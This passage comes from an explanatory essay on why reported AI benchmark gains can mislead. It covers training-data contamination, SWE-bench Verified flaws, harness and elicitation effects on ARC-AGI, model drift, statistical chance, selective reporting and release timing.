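Contamination could instead explain part of that result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that the Qwen2.5 models' initial training data included widely used mathematics benchmarks, such as MATH-500. Practice may therefore have helped the base model produce answers it had already memorized. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by keeping half of the questions out of the practice, and models did about equally well on both halves. But that check cannot detect an earlier leak of the whole benchmark. The lead also shrank substantially in Llama models, which makes it less likely that Qwen's contamination explains the whole result.

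Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) write in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that ordinary testing remains useful for judging a model as delivered, while testing after equal practice shows what the model could achieve after adaptation. A company choosing a model to use tomorrow needs the ordinary score, but someone estimating how fast general ability is rising needs both scores.

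### One model that could play chess

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text rather than replying in a conversation. When users gave it the moves of an unfinished chess game, it played strong, consistently legal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* puts its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, at about 1800–2000, and ChatGPT's at about 1000 with a suitable prompt. A player rated 800 points higher than an opponent should score about 99%, counting a draw as half a win.

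Anyone who judged AI by chess would have seen a leap in September 2023, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and then a long decline. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months earlier, and it was better at most other things, but it made illegal moves when Carlini (2023) compared the two models in *Playing chess with large language models*. More than a year later, the blogger Dynomight tried many models and found that all but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were terrible at chess, according to *21st November 2024* (2024), an entry in Simon Willison's link blog. GPT-5.5, a far more recent model, has a rating of only about 1100 in full games, though on a scale that may differ from the human one.

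The evidence that training data explains the difference in chess skill is circumstantial. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may well have learned from a similar collection. A model with 50 million parameters reached a rating of about 1300 after a day of training on 5 million games, so decent play depends more on suitable data than on general ability.

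But data can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was also trained on the games and still played badly. The chat format seems to have kept it from using some of what it had learned. Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, mainly by showing it three examples and having it repeat the earlier moves before choosing its own. So the difference between the two releases came from both the data and the way users posed the task.

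### How to detect contamination

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests they report, and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap without the data. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect checks, such as writing new questions after a model's training has ended, as Caplan in effect did with his new midterm. A lower score on the new questions than on the old ones suggests memorization, if the new questions are no harder. *Reasoning or Memorization?* generates arithmetic problems of any chosen length and difficulty, so people don't have to write the questions.

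Testers can also reword old questions or change the names and numbers in them. A model that remembers only the original wording will do worse, but one that remembers the underlying solution may not. Or testers can keep part of a benchmark private and compare scores on the two parts. This reveals leaked questions if the parts are equally hard, but it misses training on similar tasks, which raises both scores.

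Developers can search the training data for material that overlaps with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact copies, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Comparing meanings matters because simpler filters miss most reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) showed this for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. It searched for items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it, and found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the published filters it tested removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

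They then measured how much duplicates help. Training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised its accuracy from 66% to about 86–88%, and accuracy rose as much on the held-out half. Testing on held-out questions from the same benchmark would therefore not have revealed the effect of the duplicates. The score on a detective-story benchmark stayed flat, which suggests that the gain was narrow, but Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test from the start. By contrast, training on reworded problems from MBPP, a programming benchmark, also raised accuracy on another one, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

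In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues included four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-out MuSR questions than versions trained without duplicates. But the test duplicated 125 questions at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. Part of Olmo 3's gap also arose because the version without duplicates got worse during training. The experiment shows that reworded questions can inflate a score substantially, but not that they add 10 points to a typical release's score.

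### The problems with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard part of model announcements. Each problem comes from a resolved bug report or feature request in a public Python project, and a model's code must pass the project's tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

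One reason was faulty grading. Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark). Many tests required details that the problem description left out, such as a particular function name. The flaws made these problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description alone, so a model with no other information about them could hardly score above 84%.

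The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A ceiling so close to the best score could have caused this apparent slowdown in AI coding while ability kept rising.

The other reason was contamination, which pushes scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out, along with the software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month gain. OpenAI did not report how many of them earlier models had also solved, so how much of the gain came from contamination is unknown.

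OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. This is good evidence that all three had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of exposure.

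### When targeted gains are real progress

Developers often make a model useful by training it for a task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, more than 2,300 meters above sea level. Runners who had prepared at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers let everyone train that way rather than forbid it. *Leaderboard Incentives* supports a similar policy with game theory. It proves that developers have no stable set of strategies under current benchmarks, since at least one could always gain by changing its own. Under mild conditions, tuning all models equally before the test produces a single stable outcome in which they rank by their underlying quality.

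A bolder argument is that the speed of targeted gains is itself a measure of AI progress, because if developers can bring a model to a professional standard on almost any task within months, AI will soon do a great deal of work, even if each gain is narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues accept a version of this objection to their own study. They grant that developers may be able to train models on all common tasks, and that weak generalization to unfamiliar tasks would then matter less in practice. They reply that developers should in that case say openly that they are doing this, and that even excellent performance on familiar kinds of problem may not amount to being able to handle new ones.

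The equal-practice experiment gives the argument some support. Older models gained about 22 points on GSM8K from practice that used very little compute compared with their initial training. Models with more training compute also scored higher after the same practice, so general ability and preparation both contribute to the score. A rapid gain on a targeted task may be possible only because the underlying model is already strong.

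Chess shows how much a model's abilities can depend on what developers choose to target. Training a small model to play fairly well is cheap, yet general chat models remained weak at chess for years, probably because few developers thought it worth the effort. If the same is true of many jobs, poor scores today are weak evidence about how soon AI could do them.

To support the bolder argument, targeted gains would have to hold up in real work and on new tasks that outsiders write after training. A list of tasks fixed in advance would also help, so that failures count as well as successes, as would a record of the data, computing power and staff time each success took. If the number of successes rose each year, or each success at similar difficulty took fewer resources, that would be evidence that progress is speeding up. A single release announcement usually lacks this evidence, because it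 reports the tasks on which preparation worked and leaves out the failed attempts and the resources used.

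## How much can test conditions, chance and selection add to a gain?

Two scores can also differ because testers ran the models under different conditions, or because one model was lucky. For a single benchmark,

observed gain = effect of the better model + effect of different test conditions + chance

People are more likely to hear about large gains, so selection favors the gains that test conditions and chance increased most. Chance can easily add ten points on a small benchmark, and a change in test conditions has added as much as 70.

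### Tools, attempts and computing time

*Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance. In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web for up to 30 minutes before answering, scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. The previous leaders, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, had scored about 9%. McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, called this a nearly threefold jump.

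The agent ran on o3, a newer model than o1, and also had web search and more time. OpenAI had not yet released o3, so outsiders could not test it without the agent. There is some evidence that newer models were improving on the exam anyway. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same standard prompt. On the text-only questions, R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, scored 13.4%. The rest of the gap could come from search, extra time or the difference between o3-mini and o3. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 74.2% on the exam with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

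Davis (2025), in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, made a cleaner comparison by changing one setting on one model. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 65% on his mathematics problems without web search and about 83% with it. Yet he saw little sign that the model had looked anything up. It listed web pages for only one problem, which it got wrong, and none of those pages helped. OpenAI had published almost nothing about what the search option did, so turning it on may have changed more than web access.

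More attempts can also raise a score. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the test taker works out a rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports results with 6 attempts per puzzle and with 1,024.

| Puzzles | 6 samples | 1,024 samples | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
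|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 private | 75.7% | 87.5% | 11.8 | 0.81 |
| 400 public | 82.8% | 91.5% | 8.7 | 0.80 |

The odds of success slightly more than doubled on both sets, by almost the same factor. On the private puzzles, this gain took about 172 times as much computing, and ARC Prize's estimate of the cost rose from $26 to $4,560 per puzzle. People solved such puzzles for about $5 each.

ARC Prize could only guess how o3 combined many attempts into one answer, but majority voting shows why extra attempts can matter so much. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote over 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 2% of the time. Voting therefore makes a test more discriminating, in the sense of item response theory, and can widen a 20-point gap between two models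 to about 96 points.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the preview, with 41% on the private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing time available. It had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on ARC puzzles. Scores under the name "o3" fell by at least 23 points in four months, even though OpenAI could still build the stronger system.

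ARC-AGI-1 was already close to saturation when o3 was tested on it, and models have since mastered its successor, ARC-AGI-2, too. Neither version of the released o3 that ARC Prize could score reached 3% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 contest, whose results came out on 4 December, scored 91.25%.

### The software around the model

The largest effects of test conditions in 2026 came from the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

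OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games, and it describes what it found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the details in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past actions and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

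ARC Prize tested the next major OpenAI model with both its standard harness and a "provider adapter" that retains reasoning in a similar way. It published the comparison on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports later results.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
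| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, and about two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, a gain of 92 points. With the standard harness both times, the gain is 55 points, so the change of harness accounts for the other 37. The choice of harness also affects how much progress the next release appears to bring. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 7.6 points with the standard harness but by only 0.1 with the adapter, because GPT-6 Astra's score with it was already almost 100%.

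GPT-6 Astra's result required a better model as well as a harness, contrary to the title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol also had a harness that retained its reasoning, but scored only 38.3%. More elaborate software can make up for much of that difference, however. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got 95.35% from GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra worked out compact logical rules for the games itself. A new release may therefore score much higher than an older model without such software, but only slightly higher than the same older model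 with it.

The effect of extra reasoning time also depends on the harness. With the standard harness, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the model scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. There is no fixed number of points to subtract for a tool or a longer time limit, because the effect depends on the model and the rest of the test setup.

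A standard harness shows whether a new model does better than an older one under the same restrictions, while the best available harness shows what people can now accomplish. Testers can use either to estimate the pace of progress if they use it for both models. If they give only the newer model the better harness, they credit a single release with months of work on agent software.

### Models that change after release

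Developers also change models that are already in use. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the original study, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which seemed to show that it had lost an ability within three months. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

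All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any mathematics. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the apparent collapse in accuracy was mostly a change in the default answer. The March version often listed the possible divisors and stated that none worked, without trying them.

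Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This 33-point drop is smaller than the original 95 points but still large, and 51% is about what guessing would score. The choice of composites may explain part of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised test included some that are easy to recognize, such as even numbers. The March version could have done well on those without a general method for testing primes.

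Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count happy numbers, which reach 1 if you repeatedly replace a number with the sum of its squared digits. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, but when they didn't, it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version had largely stopped benefiting from the instruction to reason in steps, and on the prime number questions it often just answered yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish such changes in behavior from changes in capability, which they say come mainly from the expensive initial training. A user whose prompts no longer work is worse off either way, but the drop in accuracy is poor evidence that the developer can no longer build a model that does the task.

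Formatting had similar effects. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put marks around its code that made the answer invalid as a program. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. On a set of questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between the two versions. The March version had sometimes found the right answer but written it in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

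### The size of chance differences

Even if nothing about the test changes, a score depends on which questions the testers happened to include and on randomness in the model's answers. If a model's true success rate on questions of some kind is p, and testers ask n independent questions, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score's standard error is the typical distance between the score and the model's true rate. For two models tested separately, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On 100 questions, with scores near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for each score and 7.1 points for the difference. The usual 95% threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so two equally able models will differ by more than about 14 points one time in twenty.

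| Number of questions | Standard error near 50% (points) | 95% range for a difference near 50% | 95% range for a difference near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | ±31 | ±19 |
| 50 | 7.1 | ±20 | ±12 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±14 | ±8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±6 | ±4 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | ±3 | ±2 |

Chance cannot explain the jump on Humanity's Last Exam, where the standard errors were below one point. On the 100 private ARC puzzles, the 11.8-point difference between o3's two scores is 2.2 standard errors, just past the 95% level. The difference on the 400 public puzzles is much stronger evidence, at 3.7 standard errors. GPT-4's fall from 52% to 10% on 50 programming problems is far too large to be chance. The rise from 52% to 70% after the answers were cleaned up is not quite large enough to rule out chance by this method.

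Repeated runs remove only some of this uncertainty. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of all questions of a certain kind and a 10% chance on the rest. One run on 100 randomly chosen questions estimates its overall success rate with a standard error of 5 points. Averaging ten runs on the same questions reduces that only to 4.1, because the choice of questions still matters. If the goal is only to measure performance on those 100 questions, ten runs cut the standard error from 3 points to about 1. A test with more questions would have a smaller standard error in both cases.

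Giving both models the same questions helps because an unusually hard set then hurts both. What matters is how often their results differ. Let g be the number of questions that only the newer model gets right, and l the number that only the older one gets right:

gain = (g − l) ÷ n

SE of gain ≈ √(g + l − (g − l)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Whether luck could explain a rise from 50 to 60 correct answers out of 100 depends on how many individual answers changed. If the newer model gets 12 questions right that the older one missed, and misses 2 that the older one got right, the standard error of the gain is 3.6 points and the improvement is unlikely to be luck. If those numbers are 30 and 20, the standard error is 7 points and luck is a reasonable explanation. The total scores are the same in both cases, so testers need to publish results for each question to let readers tell them apart.

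Caplan's midterm has only eight questions, but GPT-4 beat ChatGPT on every one. If each question had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen once in 256 tries. Davis's comparison is weaker evidence than its 18-point difference suggests. His test has 24 items if you count the parts of two problems separately. The version with web search got four right that the other missed, and missed one that the other got right. If each of those five items had been equally likely to go either way, the version with web search would do at least that well 19% of the time. Davis considers the sample too small for a confident conclusion.

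Running the same version twice shows how much of the difference between versions comes from randomness in the answers. On a survey of opinion questions, Chen and colleagues found that two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed between the March and June versions. A total score can also change little when large gains and losses on individual questions offset each other. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points between the versions, though 12.2% of its answers were different.

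### Which gains people hear about

Suppose that a new model is no better than the old one, and a developer compares them on 40 benchmarks. Each measured gain is zero on average, with an independent standard error of 4 points, about what a 300-question benchmark would give if both models scored near 50%. The largest of the 40 gains will average about 9 points, and there is a 64% chance that at least one benchmark shows a statistically significant improvement at the 95% level. If every true gain were 3 points, the largest measured gain would average about 12.

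The effect grows slowly with the number of benchmarks. The largest chance gain averages about 5 points among 5 benchmarks, 6 among 10, and 10 among 100. The average of all 40 gains has a chance error of only 0.6 points, so announcing the full list in advance and reporting its average removes most of the problem. Repeating the most impressive test on new questions also helps, because the luck that made it stand out is unlikely to recur. Bayes' rule can help correct a gain selected for its size.

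Developers choose among test conditions as well as benchmarks. According to an EconoTimes article of 28 October 2026, OpenAI highlighted the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 99.9%, in its announcement of the model. The announcement gave no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically useful work. The missing result was not necessarily bad, but readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the new model had improved at that kind of work.

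Researchers can also introduce selection while running a test. Zeng and colleagues reran games on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the higher of the two scores. They disclose this rule, but it can only raise the total. If a game were equally likely to score 0 or 100, keeping the better of two runs would raise its average score from 50 to 75 without any improvement in the model. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to older models.

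Missing answers can also bias a score. At its high reasoning setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. Faster answers were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings failed. The score on all 100 puzzles could range from about 30%, if every missing answer were counted as wrong, to 93%, if every one were counted as right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard and warned that 82% would probably overstate the model's ability.

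Public attention is also selective, because people talk about results that surprise them or confirm what they suspect. Many users already believed in mid-2023 that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why the prime-number result spread so widely. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opens with GPT-4's fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. In the same study, GPT-3.5 improved on those questions almost as much as GPT-4 had declined, and both models gained 2 points on visual puzzles.

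Informal tests are especially prone to distortion by chance and selective reporting. If 1,000 people each try two equally able models on 20 questions, and both models get about half right on average, around 40 people will see the newer model score at least 30 percentage points higher. Around 40 others will see it score at least 30 points lower. If only the first group posts its results, readers will find dozens of independent reports of a large improvement even though the models are equally able.

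### Questions chosen because models fail them

The makers of a new benchmark often leave out questions that current models can answer, since easy questions would not separate the next generation of models. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues had contributors try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and a question went forward only if the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, failing meant doing worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went to expert review, and the final exam has 2,500.

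Phan and colleagues write that the low initial scores are "partially by design", because the questions were selected for the models' failures. They explain that the models still scored above zero because their answers vary, so some questions passed the filter only because a model was unlucky. Suppose that a model can never answer 700 of 1,000 candidate questions and answers the other 300 correctly half the time. The filter removes the 150 or so that it gets right, leaving about 850. When the same model takes the finished test, it gets about 75 right, so its score rises from 0% to 9% without any change in ability. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against treating small movements near zero as strong evidence of progress.

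The filter can also exaggerate the lead of a newer model. Suppose that models A and B each answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions consistently, including 350 that both get right. If the makers remove every question A can answer, A scores 0% on the remaining 500 and B scores 30%, even though they scored the same on the original set. A new release has the same advantage over the models used for filtering. Comparing two models that were not used for filtering avoids this bias.

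Later gains on a filtered benchmark can still be real. A model that scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam can answer many questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong. But filtering places each new benchmark slightly beyond what current models can do, so scores have much more room to rise than to fall. Phan and colleagues expected a rapid rise from the start, and thought scores above 50% plausible by the end of 2025. ARC Prize has likewise replaced its puzzles with harder ones as models mastered them, and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. People who follow only the newest benchmarks will keep seeing low scores rise quickly, whether progress is speeding up, slowing down or steady.

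### Release timing

A developer can also change the size of an apparent jump by choosing when to release a model. Suppose the ability of the developer's best internal model rises by one unit every month.

| Release schedule | Releases in a year | Gain at each release | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Every six months | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Once a year | 1 | 12 | 12 |

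The same year of progress looks like a breakthrough if a developer puts it all in one annual release, and like a series of minor updates if the developer releases monthly. A long gap before a release is therefore a reason to expect a bigger gain, and a small gain a few weeks after the last release is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Counting record-breaking releases creates the opposite illusion. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines that every other developer has given up and that Anthropic is holding back one far more capable model. If Anthropic releases it all at once, a chart that ranks models from worst to best rises by one place. If Anthropic instead releases 100 slightly better versions leading up to the same model, the chart rises by 100 places and seems to show an unprecedented burst of progress. On a scale of ability, the single release would look more dramatic.

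Changes in the delay between building a model and releasing it can distort the apparent rate of progress as well as the size of each step. Suppose again that internal ability rises by one unit a month, and that the delay shrinks from six months to two over four months. Public models then improve by eight units, twice the true rate. If the delay instead grows from two months to six, public models do not improve, even though internal ability is still rising by one unit a month.

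Showing a model before release makes the date of an advance ambiguous. ARC Prize announced the o3 preview's scores on 20 December 2024, and OpenAI released a different o3 on 16 April 2025. Using the first date places the advance almost four months earlier and credits it with a much higher score. The size of the gain also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. ARC Prize contrasted the preview's 75.7% with the four years that scores had taken to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. But o1 came out between GPT-4o and o3, and ARC Prize notes that it also scored far higher than GPT-4o. Leaving out o1 credits o3 with the gains of both models.

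Outsiders seldom know how long a developer has held a model back, but the error this can introduce into an estimated rate of progress shrinks as the period measured gets longer. A developer that ends a six-month delay can release at most six months of stored-up progress. If underlying progress is steady, that could triple the apparent rate over three months but would raise it by only about 17% over three years.

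## Does a gain on one task mean gains on others?

A model that improves a great deal on one task has usually improved on others too, but the size of the first gain is a poor predictor of the size of the others. For example, in April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 earned an A on Caplan's economics midterm, it scored 4 out of 90 on an exam by Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester.

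### A second economics exam

In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, Landsburg describes an exam of nine questions, each worth 10 points, taken from recent finals in his second-year course. ChatGPT scored 0. A reader with a subscription then submitted the exam to GPT-4, which scored 4 out of 90, earning 2 points on each of two questions.

In one question, a monopolist sells apples, a competitive industry sells pears, and an apple costs the same as a pear. Someone who likes both equally and cares about the gain to society must choose one. GPT-4 gave the textbook lesson that competition is efficient and monopoly is not, but wrongly concluded from it that the person should choose the pear. Landsburg's answer is the apple. A competitive industry's price equals its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, while a monopolist charges more than marginal cost. Since the two prices are equal, the apple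 must be cheaper to produce, so buying it uses fewer resources.

Landsburg also graded more strictly than Caplan. On a question about an amusement park, GPT-4 correctly calculated the owner's profit without a fence, but Landsburg gave no credit for this because students should know how to do it before the course.

Landsburg corrected his own answers after readers commented. On a question about how many families would leave a town if its grocery stores merged into a monopoly, he had left out a condition that his students received and miscalculated the monopoly price. His key has 4 families leaving. At the correct price of $7.50, each family's benefit from buying groceries falls by about $45 a month, and no family would pay more than $25 for housing, so all 20 would leave. Landsburg kept the score at zero because GPT-4 had missed the economics of the problem, regardless of the numerical answer.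 He also pointed readers to comments on two other questions. Full marks on all three would give GPT-4 32 points out of 90, or 36%, still far below its 73% on Caplan's midterm.

The scores on the two exams fit an equal improvement on both as well as they fit an improvement that did not carry over. On Caplan's midterm, GPT-4 gained 1.8 in log-odds over ChatGPT. If the gain was the same on Landsburg's much harder exam, where GPT-4 scored 4 points, ChatGPT should have scored about 0.7. ChatGPT scored 0. Landsburg's exam shows that GPT-4 was bad at this kind of question, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the gain carried over, because both scores were so close to zero.

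Nearly a year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which many people then considered the leading model, also failed. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam*, a blog post from March 2024, describes its answers to two of the questions. On a version of the fruit question with apples and pears swapped, Claude chose the competitive industry's fruit, as GPT-4 had. It also gave a textbook answer to a question about airport noise, whose correct answer depends on work for which Ronald Coase won a Nobel prize. It reached both correct answers after several rounds of leading questions. This suggests that Claude had the necessary concepts, but leading questions are of little use to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

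The questions and Landsburg's answers have been online since 2023, so a high score from a current model would be hard to interpret unless someone changed the questions.

### What correlated scores can predict

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the main evidence that a general ability affects many scores. The ECI relies on this pattern. GPT-4, which failed Landsburg's exam, was the strongest general model of its time by this measure. It led the index for about a year after its release, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

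Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that benchmarks agree more closely on how to rank models once every model has been trained for each test. We would expect this if unequal preparation had been hiding a shared ability.

However, a correlation between benchmark scores across models does not mean that a release that improves on one task will also improve on others. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children because both increase with age, but a child who went up a shoe size this month has not necessarily learned more words than usual. Benchmark scores can likewise rise together over the years because developers keep adding computing power, data and staff, even if they improve some abilities separately.

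A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a model's log-odds of success on a benchmark is the sum of its general ability, θ, and a strength specific to that benchmark, s:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = θ + s

Suppose also that, across all the models released in several years, θ has a standard deviation of 2 and s has one of 0.5. If the specific strengths are independent, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

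2² ÷ (2² + 0.5²) = 0.94

Suppose a developer now releases a model whose general ability is 0.3 higher than its predecessor's, but whose specific strengths are unrelated to the predecessor's. The change in s on each benchmark has a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than twice the general gain, so the new model would do worse than the old one on about a third of benchmarks. If it gained 1.5 on one benchmark, its average gain on the others would still be only 0.3. Even if scores correlate almost perfectly across models, we may therefore learn little about other tasks from one release's best result.

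In practice, developers reuse data and methods, so a model often keeps its predecessor's strengths and its gains are more even than in this example. General gains also add up. After ten such releases, θ would have risen by 3, while the change in specific strengths would still have a standard deviation of 0.7, so the newest model would beat the first on almost every benchmark. A common factor is therefore much more useful for predicting progress over several years than differences between one release and the next.

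### Work that is hard to check

The largest gaps between tasks in 2026 were between work a computer can check and work that calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results on both in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

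METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models may still have been improving at such work despite these results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The number of usable designs was zero both times, so counting them would have shown no progress.

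Faisal concludes that AI is improving far more slowly on tasks where nobody can say for certain what a good answer looks like. The evidence that AI performs worse on these tasks is stronger than the evidence that it is improving more slowly on them. We can't compare the size of a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" with a doubling of the time horizon. METR also had only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

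Progress may plausibly be slower on tasks where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, because reinforcement learning is harder to use on them. Choosing a new research direction has both problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speedup in several measures of ability, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Most of the benchmarks that cover enough releases to show a change of pace test programming or mathematics.

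Learning from experience is another possible exception to general improvement. Epoch AI tests it with EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. A model that learned from its mistakes should do better in later games, but in July 2026 Epoch AI reported little evidence of this. Two weeks earlier, it had launched MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR in which models have weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%.

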